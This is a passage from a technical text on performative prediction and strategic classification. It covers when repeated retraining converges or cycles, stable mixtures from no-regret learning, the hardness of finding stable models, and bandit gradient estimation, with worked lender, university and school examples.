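If the university could also subtract a constant to cancel the inflation, it would reach the equilibrium by retraining once from a weight of 1. The loss from retraining depends partly on which models the decision-maker is willing to fit.

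### When retraining is certain to converge

Perdomo and colleagues give a condition under which retraining converges from any starting point. It involves three numbers. The sensitivity $\varepsilon$ limits how far the data move when the model changes:

$$W_1\big(D(\theta),D(\theta')\big)\le\varepsilon\,\|\theta-\theta'\|.$$

Here $D(\theta)$ is the distribution of data after agents respond to $\theta$, and $W_1$ is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance data points must move to turn one distribution into the other. The smoothness $\beta$ limits how fast the gradient of the loss changes as the model or a data point changes. The strong convexity $\gamma$ is the least curvature the loss has as a function of the model. A loss with more curvature has a sharper minimum, which shifts less when the data change.

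The theorem is that if

$$\rho=\frac{\varepsilon\beta}{\gamma}<1,$$

retraining converges to a unique stable model, and the distance to it shrinks by at least the factor $\rho$ every round. This is called convergence at a linear rate. If $\rho=0.5$, seven retrainings reduce the distance to less than a hundredth of what it was. If $\rho=0.9$, the same reduction can take 44.

To prove it, take two models $\theta$ and $\theta'$, and let $a$ and $b$ be the models that retraining produces from them. Let $F$ be the average loss on the data from $\theta$, and $F'$ the average loss on the data from $\theta'$. Strong convexity means that

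$$\gamma\|a-b\|^2\le(a-b)^\top\big(\nabla F(a)-\nabla F(b)\big).$$

Since $a$ minimises $F$ and $b$ minimises $F'$, both $\nabla F(a)$ and $\nabla F'(b)$ are zero. (If the set of allowed models has a boundary, inequalities replace these equations, and the argument still works.) The right-hand side therefore equals

$$(a-b)^\top\big(\nabla F'(b)-\nabla F(b)\big).$$

The two gradients in this expression are for the same model $b$ and differ only in the data. The data differ by an average distance of at most $\varepsilon\|\theta-\theta'\|$, and each unit of distance changes the gradient by at most $\beta$. The expression is therefore at most $\|a-b\|\,\beta\varepsilon\,\|\theta-\theta'\|$, and dividing by $\gamma\|a-b\|$ gives

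$$\|a-b\|\le\frac{\varepsilon\beta}{\gamma}\,\|\theta-\theta'\|.$$

So retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most $\rho$. This makes it a contraction, and by Banach's fixed-point theorem, repeated retraining converges to a single fixed point. Setting $\theta'$ to that fixed point gives the rate of convergence.

Perdomo and colleagues also show that none of the assumptions can be dropped. Suppose a model predicts a single number $y$ with squared error, and deploying the prediction $\theta$ makes the outcome $1+\varepsilon\theta$, so each retraining replaces $\theta$ with $1+\varepsilon\theta$. If $\varepsilon$ is below 1, the predictions converge to $1/(1-\varepsilon)$. If $\varepsilon$ equals 1, they grow by 1 every round and no stable model exists. If $\varepsilon$ is above 1, they diverge even faster. Without strong convexity, retraining can fail to converge however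 small the sensitivity is.

The theorem doesn't cover the lender's example because the lender's loss is neither smooth nor strongly convex, so $\rho$ is undefined. The lender is either right or wrong about an applicant, so the loss for that applicant jumps at one cutoff and is flat everywhere else. The data are not too sensitive. If the cutoff rises by a small amount $d$, about a fifth of all applicants climb $d$ further, and a share $d$ of all applicants give up and drop back by about 0.2. The average movement is about $0.4d$, so the sensitivity is only about 0.4. If many applicants had exactly the same score, the sensitivity condition would fail too, since they would all start or stop climbing at once. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* treats such jumps as a common practical problem. In Wisconsin, where public schools assign help to students whose predicted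 chance of graduating falls below a cutoff, the graduation rate jumps at that cutoff.

The university example also violates the theorem's assumptions. A student whose result is exactly 0 gets the same score under every weight, so the loss for that student has no curvature. Retraining still converges for $c=1$, because the formula for $\theta_{t+1}$ shrinks the distance between any two weights to at most 0.65 times its previous value. This is possible because the theorem's assumptions are sufficient for convergence but not necessary.

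When $\rho$ is above 1, a stable model may still exist. Perdomo and colleagues prove that one does if the loss is convex and continuous, the set of allowed models is closed and bounded, and the sensitivity is finite. But Anagnostides and colleagues prove that finding one is PPAD-hard once $\rho$ exceeds 1, which makes it at least as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium of an arbitrary two-player game. They show this for strategic classification in particular by turning any such game into a classification problem where any stable classifier gives an approximate equilibrium of the game. The hardness result applies only to finding a single stable model, and a decision-maker who randomises among several models can avoid it.

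Using older data can help retraining converge. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) shows that the rate in the theorem is the best possible for methods that refit only on the latest data, and that methods that also use data from earlier deployments can converge faster and on more problems. In the university example, suppose the weight starts again from 1 and each refit after the first uses the last two rounds of students equally. The swings in the weight partly cancel, and after six retrainings it is about 0.009 from its stable value, compared with 0.019 when each refit uses only the last round. The weight still settles at 0.68, because after enough rounds all the data in the pool come from models close to the stable one.

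### How far the stable model can be from the best one

Perdomo and colleagues prove that every stable model $\theta_S$ and every best commitment $\theta^*$ satisfy

$$\|\theta^*-\theta_S\|\le\frac{2L_z\varepsilon}{\gamma},$$

where $L_z$ limits how much the loss on a data point changes per unit that the point moves. To see why, let $d$ be the distance between the two models. On the data from $\theta_S$, the model $\theta^*$ has a loss at least $\gamma d^2/2$ higher, because $\theta_S$ is the minimum there and the loss curves upward. Switching $\theta^*$ to its own data can reduce its loss by at most $L_z\varepsilon d$. If that were less than $\gamma d^2/2$, then $\theta^*$ would have a higher deployed loss than $\theta_S$ and could not be the best commitment. So $\gamma d^2/2$ is at most $L_z\varepsilon d$, which gives the bound.

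The bound is reassuring when agents barely respond, but it can be too loose to mean anything. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, give an example where retraining converges to the worst possible model. The data consist of a single value $z=\varepsilon\theta$, and the loss is

$$\ell(z;\theta)=-\beta\theta z+\frac{\gamma}{2}\theta^2.$$

Suppose $\beta=\gamma=1$, $\varepsilon=0.8$, and $\theta$ ranges from $-1$ to 1. Each retraining multiplies $\theta$ by 0.8, so the model converges to 0, as the theorem guarantees. But the deployed loss is $-0.3\theta^2$, which is highest at 0 and lowest at $-1$ and 1. A decision-maker who starts at 1 has a loss of $-0.3$, and every retraining increases it. If $\theta$ could range from $-10$ to 10, the gap in loss between the stable model and the best would be 30 instead of 0.3. The distance bound is too loose to help. In the smaller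 range, it allows a distance of 1.6, but no model is more than 1 away from 0.

This happens whenever $\rho$ is between 0.5 and 1 in the example, so a guarantee that retraining converges does not guarantee a good result. Miller and colleagues also describe a self-fulfilling case where every model is stable. If predicting $\theta x$ makes the average outcome equal to $\theta x$, refitting always returns the same $\theta$, even though the outcomes become more variable and the deployed loss rises as $\theta$ grows.

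These examples are artificial, and the size of the gap in ordinary problems depends on how people's responses change the data. Kabra and Patel (2024), in *The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity*, work it out for a model that predicts a single number with squared error. Suppose the average outcome rises by $m$ and its standard deviation by $s$ for each unit that the prediction rises, with $m$ below 1. If only the average responds, the stable model is also the best commitment. If the spread responds too, the deployed loss of the stable model is higher by a share of

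$$\frac{s^2}{(1-m)^2}.$$

With $m=s=0.5$, it is twice as high as necessary. Retraining adjusts to the new average but does not account for how a lower prediction would have made outcomes less variable.

Kabra and Patel also find that, unlike with unlimited data, retraining never fully converges if the decision-maker samples the same number of people each round, because the random error in one model affects the data for the next. When only the average responds, the expected squared error eventually becomes $1/(1-m^2)$ times the ordinary sampling error. That factor is 1.3 for $m=0.5$ and 5.3 for $m=0.9$. Increasing the sample size each round solves this, and so does a growing penalty for moving away from the previous model. A penalty on large predictions can move the stable point to the best commitment, but setting it correctly requires knowing how people respond.

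### The credit-scoring simulation

Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining on a simulated lender, using real credit records for 18,357 people from a public dataset, about 45% of whom had defaulted. Each person has ten features, scaled to mean 0 and variance 1, and the lender predicts default with a logistic regression. Borrowers can change three of the features: the share of their available credit they use, their number of open credit lines, and their number of real estate loans. They want the lowest possible predicted risk but face a quadratic cost for changes, so each borrower shifts these features by $-\varepsilon$ times their weights in the model. Borrowers respond as the university's students do, with $\varepsilon=1/c$, except that borrowers want a lower score. Changing features does not affect whether a borrower defaults.

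The researchers made the loss strongly convex by penalizing large weights, which gave $\gamma=1000/18{,}357$, or about 0.054. They estimated $\beta$ to be at least 2, so the theorem guarantees convergence only for $\varepsilon$ below about 0.027. Of the values of $\varepsilon$ they tried, only 0.01 is below this threshold.

Retraining converged within a few rounds when $\varepsilon$ was small and failed to converge when it was large. A slower version takes one gradient step per round instead of refitting completely. None of the tested values of $\varepsilon$ met the stricter condition that guarantees its convergence, but it still converged for the small ones. In a version with only two features, both of which borrowers could change, retraining ended close to the best commitment when $\varepsilon$ was small and oscillated when it was large.

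The simulation supports the theory's main prediction and suggests that its conditions are stricter than necessary. It is weaker evidence about real lending because, although the credit records are real, a formula generates all the responses. The formula shifts everyone's features by the same amount, and no one in the simulation finds gaming easier than anyone else or misunderstands the model.

Miller and colleagues later used the same simulator to compare two gradient-based forms of retraining with methods that aim for the best commitment. With $\varepsilon=0.0001$, the retraining methods were significantly less accurate, probably because they had not yet reached the stable model. The researchers instead take the gap as evidence that stable models perform worse, but when features move by only a ten-thousandth of the model's weights, the stable model and the best commitment should have almost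 the same deployed loss, unless the weights are enormous. With $\varepsilon=100$, the retraining methods stopped improving after about 10,000 samples, while a method that first estimated how borrowers respond was only a little less accurate than it had been with $\varepsilon=0.0001$. This result fits the theory better, although none of the methods is guaranteed to converge at that value.

### Which features retraining comes to rely on

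A feature can predict an outcome because it causes the outcome or only because the two share a cause. Income affects whether somebody can repay a loan, while education may predict repayment mainly because both depend on family background. *Causal Strategic Classification* (Horowitz and Rosenfeld, 2023) shows that retraining faces different problems with the two kinds of feature. When people change a feature that is only correlated with the outcome, those with the same new value started from different values, so the old relationship between feature and outcome no longer holds. If they change a causal feature, and the unobserved causes are independent of it, the relationship still holds and only the number of people at each value changes.

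Retraining on causal features alone does not solve the problem, as a change to the lender's example shows. Suppose a higher score now makes people better borrowers, and an applicant is qualified if their score plus a hidden factor is at least 0.5. The hidden factor is independent of the score and uniform between $-0.1$ and 0.1. With a cutoff of 0.50, everyone between 0.3 and 0.5 raises their score to 0.5, where half of them are qualified. The lender is wrong about 12.5% of all applicants, but retraining leaves the cutoff where it is, because people who score above 0.5 are still more likely than not to be qualified. A cutoff of 0.60 would avoid all errors. Everyone who starts between 0.4 and 0.6 would raise their score to 0.6 and be qualified whatever their hidden factor, and nobody who starts below 0.4 would be qualified or able to reach the cutoff.

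Góis, Hegde and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment*, prove a general version of the second half of this example. Suppose hidden factors can decide the outcome only within a limited range of the causal features, and people are willing to make the changes needed to move above that range. Then some classifier that uses only causal features makes no errors after people respond, and it still makes none if they become willing to make larger changes. A classifier that also uses correlated features gives people a way to pass without improving. When hidden factors matter everywhere, however, they find a trade-off, because dropping the correlated features also discards information about those factors. The theorem describes a demanding rule that a decision-maker could commit to, but in the lender's case retraining from 0.50 never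 reaches it.

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, takes a more favourable view of retraining. One of his examples is a video platform that predicts how long people will watch each video and gives more prominence to those with high predictions, which makes people watch them longer. Suppose the average outcome for an item with features $x$ is

$$a f^*(x)+b\,h(x),$$

where $h$ is the deployed prediction and $f^*$ is a stable signal, such as the quality of the video, that the prediction does not affect. The platform retrains with squared error and a penalty of strength $\delta$ on large predictions. Each new model is then

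$$f_{t+1}=\frac{a f^*+b f_t}{1+\delta}.$$

If $|b|<1+\delta$, the models converge to a multiple of $f^*$. With $a=0.1$, $b=0.9$ and no penalty, predictions drive most of the outcome at first, but each retraining removes a tenth of the remaining distance to $f^*$. If $b=3$, retraining diverges without a penalty but converges with any penalty $\delta$ above 2. The platform can therefore end up ranking videos by quality even when its predictions influence the outcome much more than quality does.

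Hardt stresses that the final predictions preserve the direction of the signal but not its size. With $a=0.1$, $b=3$ and $\delta=5$, they are a thirtieth of $f^*$. This doesn't matter for ranking videos, but a lender who compares predictions with a fixed cutoff would make very different decisions. Even the ranking can be wrong if predictions affect some items more strongly than others. For example, if two videos of equal quality have $a=0.1$ and no penalty, but $b$ is 0.9 for one and 0.5 for the other, the first ends up with a prediction five times as high.

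The result also requires that deployment neither removes any kind of person from the data nor adds a new kind, though it may greatly change how common each kind is. Gaming a cutoff breaks this condition, because the lender's applicants leave the range just below the cutoff empty and gather at a single score. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that retraining will find the people who would repay.

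## When retraining cycles, and how to stop it

Retraining always settles when the ratio $\rho$ is below 1. Above that, it may still settle, or it may cycle between models forever. The university's problem shows where settling gives way to cycling. Each refit replaces the weight $\theta$ with $1/(1+\theta^2/c^2)$, where $c$ sets the cost of inflating a test result. When $c=1$, the weight settles at 0.68.

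### What happens when gaming gets cheaper

Suppose inflating their results takes students a quarter of the effort it did before, so that $c=0.25$. If the university starts with a weight of 1, retraining gives weights of 0.059, 0.948, 0.065, 0.937, 0.067 and so on, eventually alternating between 0.933 and 0.067.

Each refit seems reasonable given the data it uses. When the test has a weight of 0.067, students barely inflate their results, and on those data a weight of 0.933 has a loss of only 0.067. Once the university deploys that weight, students raise their results by 3.7 standard deviations and the loss is 12.1. The test now looks almost useless, so the university cuts its weight back to 0.067, and the loss falls to 0.87. The loss averages 6.5 over the cycle, compared with 1 for giving every student a score of 0.

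The cost at which cycling starts follows from a little algebra. If retraining alternates between two weights $a$ and $b$, then

$$a(c^2+b^2)=c^2\quad\text{and}\quad b(c^2+a^2)=c^2.$$

Subtracting one equation from the other gives $ab=c^2$, and substituting that back gives $a+b=1$. Two different numbers that add to 1 have a product below 1/4, so a cycle requires $c<0.5$.

A stable weight of 0.345 still exists when $c=0.25$, but retraining from any other starting weight leads to the cycle. Near a stable weight $\theta_S$, each refit multiplies a small error by $-2(1-\theta_S)$. This factor is $-0.64$ when $c=1$, so errors shrink, and $-1.31$ when $c=0.25$, so they grow.

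### Smaller steps, older data and penalties

The university can stop the cycle by moving only halfway from its old weight to the new fit. The multiplier is then the average of 1 and $-1.31$, or about $-0.16$, so errors shrink quickly. It can also fit each new weight to data from several rounds. The table shows the weights that four procedures produce from a starting weight of 1, with $c=0.25$.

| Refit | Latest round only | Halfway to the new fit | Last two rounds pooled | All rounds pooled |
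|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.059 | 0.529 | 0.059 | 0.059 |
| 2 | 0.948 | 0.356 | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| 3 | 0.065 | 0.343 | 0.888 | 0.156 |
| 4 | 0.937 | 0.345 | 0.135 | 0.194 |
| 5 | 0.067 | 0.345 | 0.134 | 0.225 |
| 6 | 0.934 | 0.345 | 0.776 | 0.249 |

All but the first end at 0.345. Pooling two rounds takes 19 refits to get within 0.1 of that value and stay there. Pooling all rounds avoids the swings but is slow, because the first round's heavy inflation stays in the data.

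In general, old data can help only so much. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* proves, for a different measure of sensitivity, that pooling two rounds raises the threshold for guaranteed convergence only from 1 to about 1.155. For the $\rho$ used here, no weighting of past datasets can guarantee that each round multiplies the distance to the stable model by less than $\rho/2$. In the paper's lending simulation, pooling two rounds nearly halved the change in loss that applicants' responses caused after each deployment. Larger pools reduced it further, but by less and less.

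Smaller steps and older data change how the university reaches the stable weight, but not the weight itself. At the stable weight of 0.345, its deployed loss is 0.655, while the best commitment is a weight of 0.282, with a loss of 0.617. Adding a penalty $\lambda\theta^2$ to the loss the university minimises does move the stable weight. Retraining from a weight $\theta$ then gives a new weight of $1/(1+\lambda+\theta^2/c^2)$, and the cycle disappears once $\lambda$ exceeds 0.59. With $\lambda=1.27$, retraining settles at the best commitment, although a university that knew $c$ well enough to choose that value could compute the commitment directly.

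Perdomo and colleagues describe a case where retraining cycles without such a penalty. The loss is $\beta y\theta$, with $\theta$ between $-1$ and 1, and deploying $\theta$ makes the outcome $y$ equal to $\varepsilon\theta$. From any start except 0, retraining flips between $-1$ and 1, however small $\varepsilon$ is, because the loss is linear in $\theta$ and so has its minimum at one end of the range. Adding $\lambda\theta^2/2$ to the loss, with $\lambda$ above $\beta\varepsilon$, makes retraining converge to 0, which is also the best commitment.

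### A learner that corrects one mistake at a time

Retraining can cycle even without complete refits. The perceptron, an algorithm for learning a linear classifier, processes one person at a time and changes its weights $w$ only when it makes a mistake. It accepts a person with features $x$ if $w\cdot x\geq0$. After wrongly accepting someone it subtracts $x$ from $w$, and after wrongly rejecting someone it adds $x$. If nobody changes their features and some linear classifier separates the qualified from the unqualified by a margin, the perceptron makes a limited number of mistakes. *The Strategic Perceptron* (Ahmadi, Beyhaghi and colleagues, 2020) shows that it can go on making mistakes forever when people change their features in response to the classifier.

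Their example has three people, each of whom will move by up to 0.5 to be accepted.

| Person | True features | Qualified |
|---|---|---|
| A | $(-1,0)$ | No |
| B | $(0,-1)$ | Yes |
| C | $(-0.5,-1)$ | No |

The perceptron starts with weights of zero and accepts everyone. It wrongly accepts A, who arrives first, and its weights become $(1,0)$. B and C then take turns. B is exactly on the boundary, and the perceptron correctly accepts B. C moves to $(0,-1)$, and the perceptron wrongly accepts C. It subtracts those features, so its weights become $(1,1)$. B is now 0.71 from the boundary and can't move that far, so the perceptron wrongly rejects B. It adds B's features, $(0,-1)$, which returns the weights to $(1,0)$, and the sequence repeats.

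Weights of $(1,0.5)$ classify every agent correctly, because B is 0.45 from the boundary and can reach it, while A and C are 0.89 away and cannot. The perceptron never finds these weights because C copies B's features exactly. The point $(0,-1)$ is therefore labeled unqualified and then qualified, and the two corrections cancel out.

Ahmadi and colleagues make two changes. Let $\alpha$ be the furthest anyone will move. First, they raise the cutoff, so acceptance now requires $w\cdot x/|w|\geq\alpha$. Second, they change how the algorithm corrects its weights when an unqualified person appears exactly at the cutoff. That person may have moved there from anywhere up to $\alpha$ away, so the algorithm moves the point back by the full $\alpha$ and uses this surrogate point for the correction instead of the observed one.

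In the example, using surrogate points would stop the cycle even with the old cutoff. C's surrogate is $(-0.5,-1)$, C's true position, so the corrections no longer cancel. The weights go from $(1,0)$ to $(1.5,1)$, $(1.5,0)$ and finally $(2,1)$, which is the same classifier as $(1,0.5)$. The higher cutoff alone would also stop the cycle. Under weights of $(1,0)$, B is exactly 0.5 from the new cutoff and gets in, assuming indifferent people move, while A and C are too far away.

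The general guarantee needs both changes. Let $w^*$ be weights that separate people's true features $z$, scaled so that $w^*\cdot z$ is at least 1 for qualified people and at most $-1$ for unqualified ones, and let $R$ be the largest distance of anyone's true features from the origin. Moving unqualified people back by the full $\alpha$ ensures that they never look better under $w^*$ than they really are, so each correction raises $w\cdot w^*$ by at least 1. The higher cutoff ensures that each correction raises $|w|^2$ by at most $(R+\alpha)^2$. After $M$ mistakes,

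$$M\leq w\cdot w^*\leq |w|\,|w^*|\leq (R+\alpha)\sqrt{M}\,|w^*|,$$

and therefore $M\leq(R+\alpha)^2|w^*|^2$. For A, B and C, this allows at most 44 mistakes, compared with 21 for the ordinary perceptron if nobody moved.

Ahmadi and colleagues also give a version for unknown costs. The method is limited in practice because it requires that a linear classifier perfectly separate everyone's true features, which few lenders could expect. Ahmadi and colleagues found examples where the method fails without perfect separation, and left that case open.

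### When no stable model exists

The university and perceptron examples each had a good outcome to converge to. Perdomo and colleagues give a small example with no stable model. Suppose a school predicts the chance $\theta$ that a student will graduate, and helps the student only if $\theta$ is at most 1/2. Students graduate if and only if they get help. The loss is the squared difference between $\theta$ and the outcome, which is 1 for graduating and 0 for not.

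If the school predicts 0, the student gets help and graduates, so refitting gives 1. If it predicts 1, the student gets no help and fails, so refitting gives 0. Retraining on the latest data therefore alternates between 0 and 1, with a loss of 1 every time. Moving only halfway to the new fit makes the swings smaller but cannot end them, because no prediction is stable. The school then alternates between 1/3 and 2/3, with a loss of 0.44 each time.

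Refitting to all past data works much better. Each new prediction is the average of the outcomes so far, giving 0, 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5, 1/2, 4/7 and so on. As outcomes accumulate, each new one affects the average less, so the predictions approach 0.5 and the loss approaches 0.25, the lowest deployed loss possible.

The prediction of 0.5 is still not stable, since a school that deployed it and refitted to the result would get 1. A stable outcome exists if the school can randomise. Suppose it tosses a coin to choose between predicting 0.50 and 0.51 for each student. Students given 0.50 graduate and those given 0.51 do not, so the average loss is 0.255. In the combined data half the students graduate, so the best fixed prediction is 0.5, with a loss of 0.25. Refitting to that data would therefore reduce the loss by only 0.005.

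*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* calls such a randomised choice a stable mixture. Formally, a distribution $m$ over models is stable to within $\epsilon$ if

$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim m}\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta)\;\leq\;\min_{\theta'}\;\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim m}\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta')+\epsilon.$$

The left side is the average loss when people respond to the model drawn for them. The right side is the average loss of one fixed model $\theta'$ on the same data. Tossing a coin between 0 and 1 fails this test because the loss is 1 on the left and 0.25 on the right.

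### How ordinary learning produces a stable mixture

A learner's regret is its total loss minus that of the best fixed model in hindsight. A no-regret learner is one whose average regret approaches zero as it deploys more models. The main theorem of the paper on online algorithms is that if such a learner deploys $T$ models, choosing uniformly at random among them gives a stable mixture, with a gap $\epsilon$ of at most the learner's regret divided by $T$. The theorem holds however people respond, even if they all jump at a cutoff, as the school's students do.

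The proof is short. In each round, the learner deploys $\theta_t$ and then sees data from people who responded to it. Apart from sampling noise, the learner's average loss over rounds is the left side of the definition, and the average loss of a fixed $\theta'$ on the same data is the right side. Regret measures this difference. The noise averages to zero because the learner chooses $\theta_t$ before drawing that round's data. Responses can be arbitrary because a no-regret guarantee must hold even against an opponent who sees each model before choosing the data.

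Refitting to all past data is a no-regret procedure when the loss is strongly convex. For the school, the general bound on the gap is $(\ln T+1)/T$, or about 0.008 after 1,000 rounds. Gradient descent with shrinking steps is also no-regret when the loss is only convex, but the bound then shrinks more slowly, as $1/\sqrt{T}$. Refitting to the latest round alone is not a no-regret procedure. In the university's cycle, it has an average loss of 6.5, while a fixed weight of 0.125 would have had a loss of 0.875 on the same data.

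Many organisations cannot deploy thousands of models. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives a method that needs only roughly $d\log(1/\epsilon)$ deployments for a model with $d$ parameters. Each deployment shows which direction would lower the loss, and the method uses this to discard some of the remaining models. It then works out, without further deployments, how often to use each deployed model. With one parameter, the search is a bisection. The school tries 0.5 and sees that the outcome is higher, tries 0.75 and sees that it is lower, then tries 0.625, and so on. After ten deployments it can toss a coin to choose between 0.5 and 0.501, with a gap of 0.0005. Refitting to all past data would need about 7,000 deployments to reach the same gap.

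These results require a convex loss. Farina and Perdomo use the loss $1-(z-\theta)^2$, which falls as the prediction moves away from the outcome. If the outcome always equals the prediction, every model has a loss of 1 on its own data, but whatever mixture of models the decision-maker uses, switching to at least one of the fixed predictions 0 and 1 would reduce the loss by at least a quarter. The lender's error rate is not convex in its cutoff either, so the guarantee would apply only if the lender trained on a convex substitute such as the logistic loss.

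Averaging the models in a stable mixture does not always give a stable model. Farina and Perdomo prove that it does for the mixtures their method finds, if the loss and responses are smooth enough and $\rho$ is at most 1. This includes $\rho=1$, where ordinary retraining can fail. In the school example, responses jump, so averaging does not work. The average of 0.50 and 0.51 is 0.505, and refitting after deploying it gives 0. The school must therefore keep randomising, and each student must respond to the model drawn for them. If students know only the odds, they may behave differently, and the guarantee no longer applies.

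Stability also does not imply the lowest deployed loss. The school gets close to its best commitment by luck. The university, refitting to all past data, approaches 0.345, which gives a deployed loss of 0.655 instead of 0.617. In the example of Miller and colleagues where retraining converges to the worst possible model, refitting to all past data also converges to that model.

### Why a single stable model can be hard to find

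A decision-maker who wants one stable model could look for a better search method than retraining. When such a model is known to exist, finding it is the kind of problem for which computer scientists use the class PPAD, where a solution must exist but may be hard to find. The standard example is a huge network of one-way links, where each node has at most one link in and one link out. Given a node where a path starts, the task is to find a node where some path ends, or another where one starts. The path from the given node must end somewhere, but following it can take exponentially many steps.

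Anagnostides and colleagues show that finding an approximately stable model is PPAD-complete when $\rho$ is even slightly above 1. A problem is PPAD-complete if it belongs to the class PPAD and every other problem in the class can be translated into it. Researchers do not expect a polynomial-time algorithm for any such problem.

One of their constructions shows why so little excess is needed. Suppose the loss is $\tfrac12\|\theta-z\|^2$ and deploying $\theta$ produces the data point $z=g(\theta)$. Retraining then replaces $\theta$ with $g(\theta)$, so a stable model is a fixed point of $g$. Take a function $T$ whose fixed points are hard to find, and let

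$$g(\theta)=(1-\lambda)\theta+\lambda T(\theta).$$

This has the same fixed points as $T$, and $\rho$ gets closer to 1 as $\lambda$ gets smaller, but the approximation then has to be more accurate. Any method that learns only by deploying models and refitting provably needs, in the worst case, a number of refits that grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

Despite these hardness results, the university can find a stable weight by bisection, because its problem has only one parameter. If refitting gives a higher weight than the one deployed, a stable weight lies above the deployed one. Anagnostides and colleagues prove hardness only for a version of strategic classification in which the decision-maker also influences what it costs people to change their features, for instance through audits. They leave the ordinary version open and suspect that it may be easier.

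### Several services learning at once

Cycles can also arise when several lenders learn from the same pool of people. In *Strategic Usage in a Multi-Learner Setting*, Shekhtman and Dean (2024) study people who cannot change their features but can choose a service that accepts them. Each service gets data only on the people who choose it.

In their smallest example, two qualified people are at $(1,1)$, and three unqualified people are at $(1,-1)$, $(-1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$. One service accepts anybody whose first feature is positive, and the other accepts anybody whose second feature is positive. The person at $(1,-1)$ therefore goes to the first service, and the person at $(-1,1)$ goes to the second. Each service has now accepted an unqualified person, so it refits its rule to its current users. The simplest rule that fits the first service's users uses only the second feature, and the simplest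 rule that fits the second service's users uses only the first. The services have swapped rules, so these two unqualified people swap services, and the cycle repeats forever.

The cycle ends if the services have memory, meaning that each refit gives past users some weight, however small. Both services then soon have data on both people and learn to reject them. Shekhtman and Dean prove that with memory the services always reach a state with no errors in finite time. Once a service has seen somebody, every later model it fits must classify that person correctly, so each new mistake has to involve a person that service has not seen before. Since there are finitely many people and services, only finitely many mistakes can occur.

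The argument requires that some classifier is right about everyone, that services keep their current model when a new one would be no better, and that people's features stay the same. Memory removes all errors here because a record of somebody at $(1,-1)$ remains true whichever service that person uses next. It only leads the university to its stable weight, because the university's old records show how students responded to an old weight.

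Shekhtman and Dean also ran simulations with five services. On data about genuine and forged banknotes, all five settled within four rounds when they used memory, but two kept oscillating without it. On 10,000 simulated bank account applications, with memory, usage stopped changing after the seventh round. Before the second test, they removed the applications that a linear classifier got wrong, so the data satisfied the theorem's main condition by design.

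For services without a perfect classifier, *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* offers a weaker guarantee. If every service uses a no-regret learner, then picking a past round uniformly at random and using all the services' models from that round is stable for all of them, meaning that no service would have done noticeably better by using one fixed model throughout. Earlier results for several learners required the squares of their $\rho$ values to add up to less than 1, which rules out even four services with $\rho=0.5$. The new guarantee has no such condition, but it requires all the services to use models from the same round. If each service picks a round independently, they can produce combinations of models that never occurred during learning, which the guarantee does not cover.

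## Learning the decision-maker's equilibrium from feedback

Retraining leads at best to a stable model. A decision-maker who wants the best commitment but does not know how people respond has to deploy different models and learn from what people do.

### The effect that retraining leaves out

Changing a model affects deployed loss in two ways. It changes the decisions made on people's current features, and it changes the features themselves. By the chain rule,

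$$\frac{d}{d\theta}\,L(\mu_{\mathrm{BR}}(\theta),\theta)=\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta}+\frac{\partial L}{\partial\mu}\,\frac{d\mu_{\mathrm{BR}}}{d\theta}.$$

Retraining stops where the direct term, $\partial L/\partial\theta$, is zero, and does not account for the other term, the effect of the model on the agents.

In the university example, let $\mu$ be the amount by which students inflate their results. The loss is $(1-\theta)^2+\theta^2\mu^2$, and students choose $\mu=\theta/c$. With $c=1$, the direct term is $-2(1-\theta)+2\theta^3$ and the omitted term is $2\theta^3$. At the stable weight of 0.68, the direct term is zero but the omitted term is 0.64, so cutting the weight by 0.01 would lower the deployed loss by about 0.006. The two terms sum to zero at the best commitment, 0.59.

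The university can calculate the direct term from its current data. The omitted term also depends on how inflation changes with the weight, which the university cannot estimate from data collected under a single weight without further assumptions.

### Perturbing the deployed model

The decision-maker can measure deployed loss directly by deploying a slightly altered model, letting people respond, and recording the loss, which includes the effect of their response. Flaxman, Kalai and McMahan (2008), in *Online convex optimization in the bandit setting*, show how to estimate a gradient from one such measurement per round.

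Let $f$ be the deployed loss and $d$ the number of parameters. In each round the decision-maker draws a random direction $u$ of length 1, deploys $\theta+\delta u$ for some small $\delta$, and calculates

$$g=\frac{d}{\delta}\,f(\theta+\delta u)\,u.$$

It then takes a small step from $\theta$ in the direction $-g$. With one parameter, $u$ is equally likely to be $1$ or $-1$, so the average of $g$ is

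$$\frac{f(\theta+\delta)-f(\theta-\delta)}{2\delta},$$

which is the slope of $f$ measured across a gap of $2\delta$.

With more parameters, $g$ is on average the gradient of a smoothed loss $\hat f(\theta)$, the average of $f$ over a ball of radius $\delta$ around $\theta$. Moving the ball slightly adds points at its front surface and removes points at its back. The gradient of the integral of $f$ over the ball is therefore the integral of $f$ times the outward direction over its surface. The surface area of the ball is $d/\delta$ times its volume, so turning both integrals into averages gives

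$$\nabla\hat f(\theta)=\frac{d}{\delta}\,\mathbb{E}\big[f(\theta+\delta u)\,u\big].$$

Suppose the lender is at 0.60, the stable cutoff where retraining from 0.50 ends, and uses $\delta=0.05$. A cutoff of 0.65 has a 5% error rate, which gives an estimate of $0.05/0.05=1$. A cutoff of 0.55 has a 15% error rate, which gives $-0.15/0.05=-3$. The average is $-1$, so on average the lender raises its cutoff until it reaches 0.70. But half of the estimates have the wrong sign. If the lender subtracts the error rate it already knows for 0.60, which is 10%, from each new error rate, both estimates become $-1$. Flaxman and colleagues do not use such a baseline because they allow the loss function to change completely from one round to the next.

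The guarantee concerns Stackelberg regret, the learner's total deployed loss minus that of the best single model, with people responding to that model. Suppose the learner runs for $T$ rounds. If the allowed models lie within a distance $R$ of the starting point and the gradient estimates are at most $G$ long, gradient descent on a convex loss has a regret of at most $RG\sqrt{T}$. For losses of at most $C$, the estimates here can be as long as $dC/\delta$. Perturbing the models and smoothing the loss adds at most $3K\delta$ per round, where $K$ limits how fast the loss changes with the model. The regret is therefore at most about

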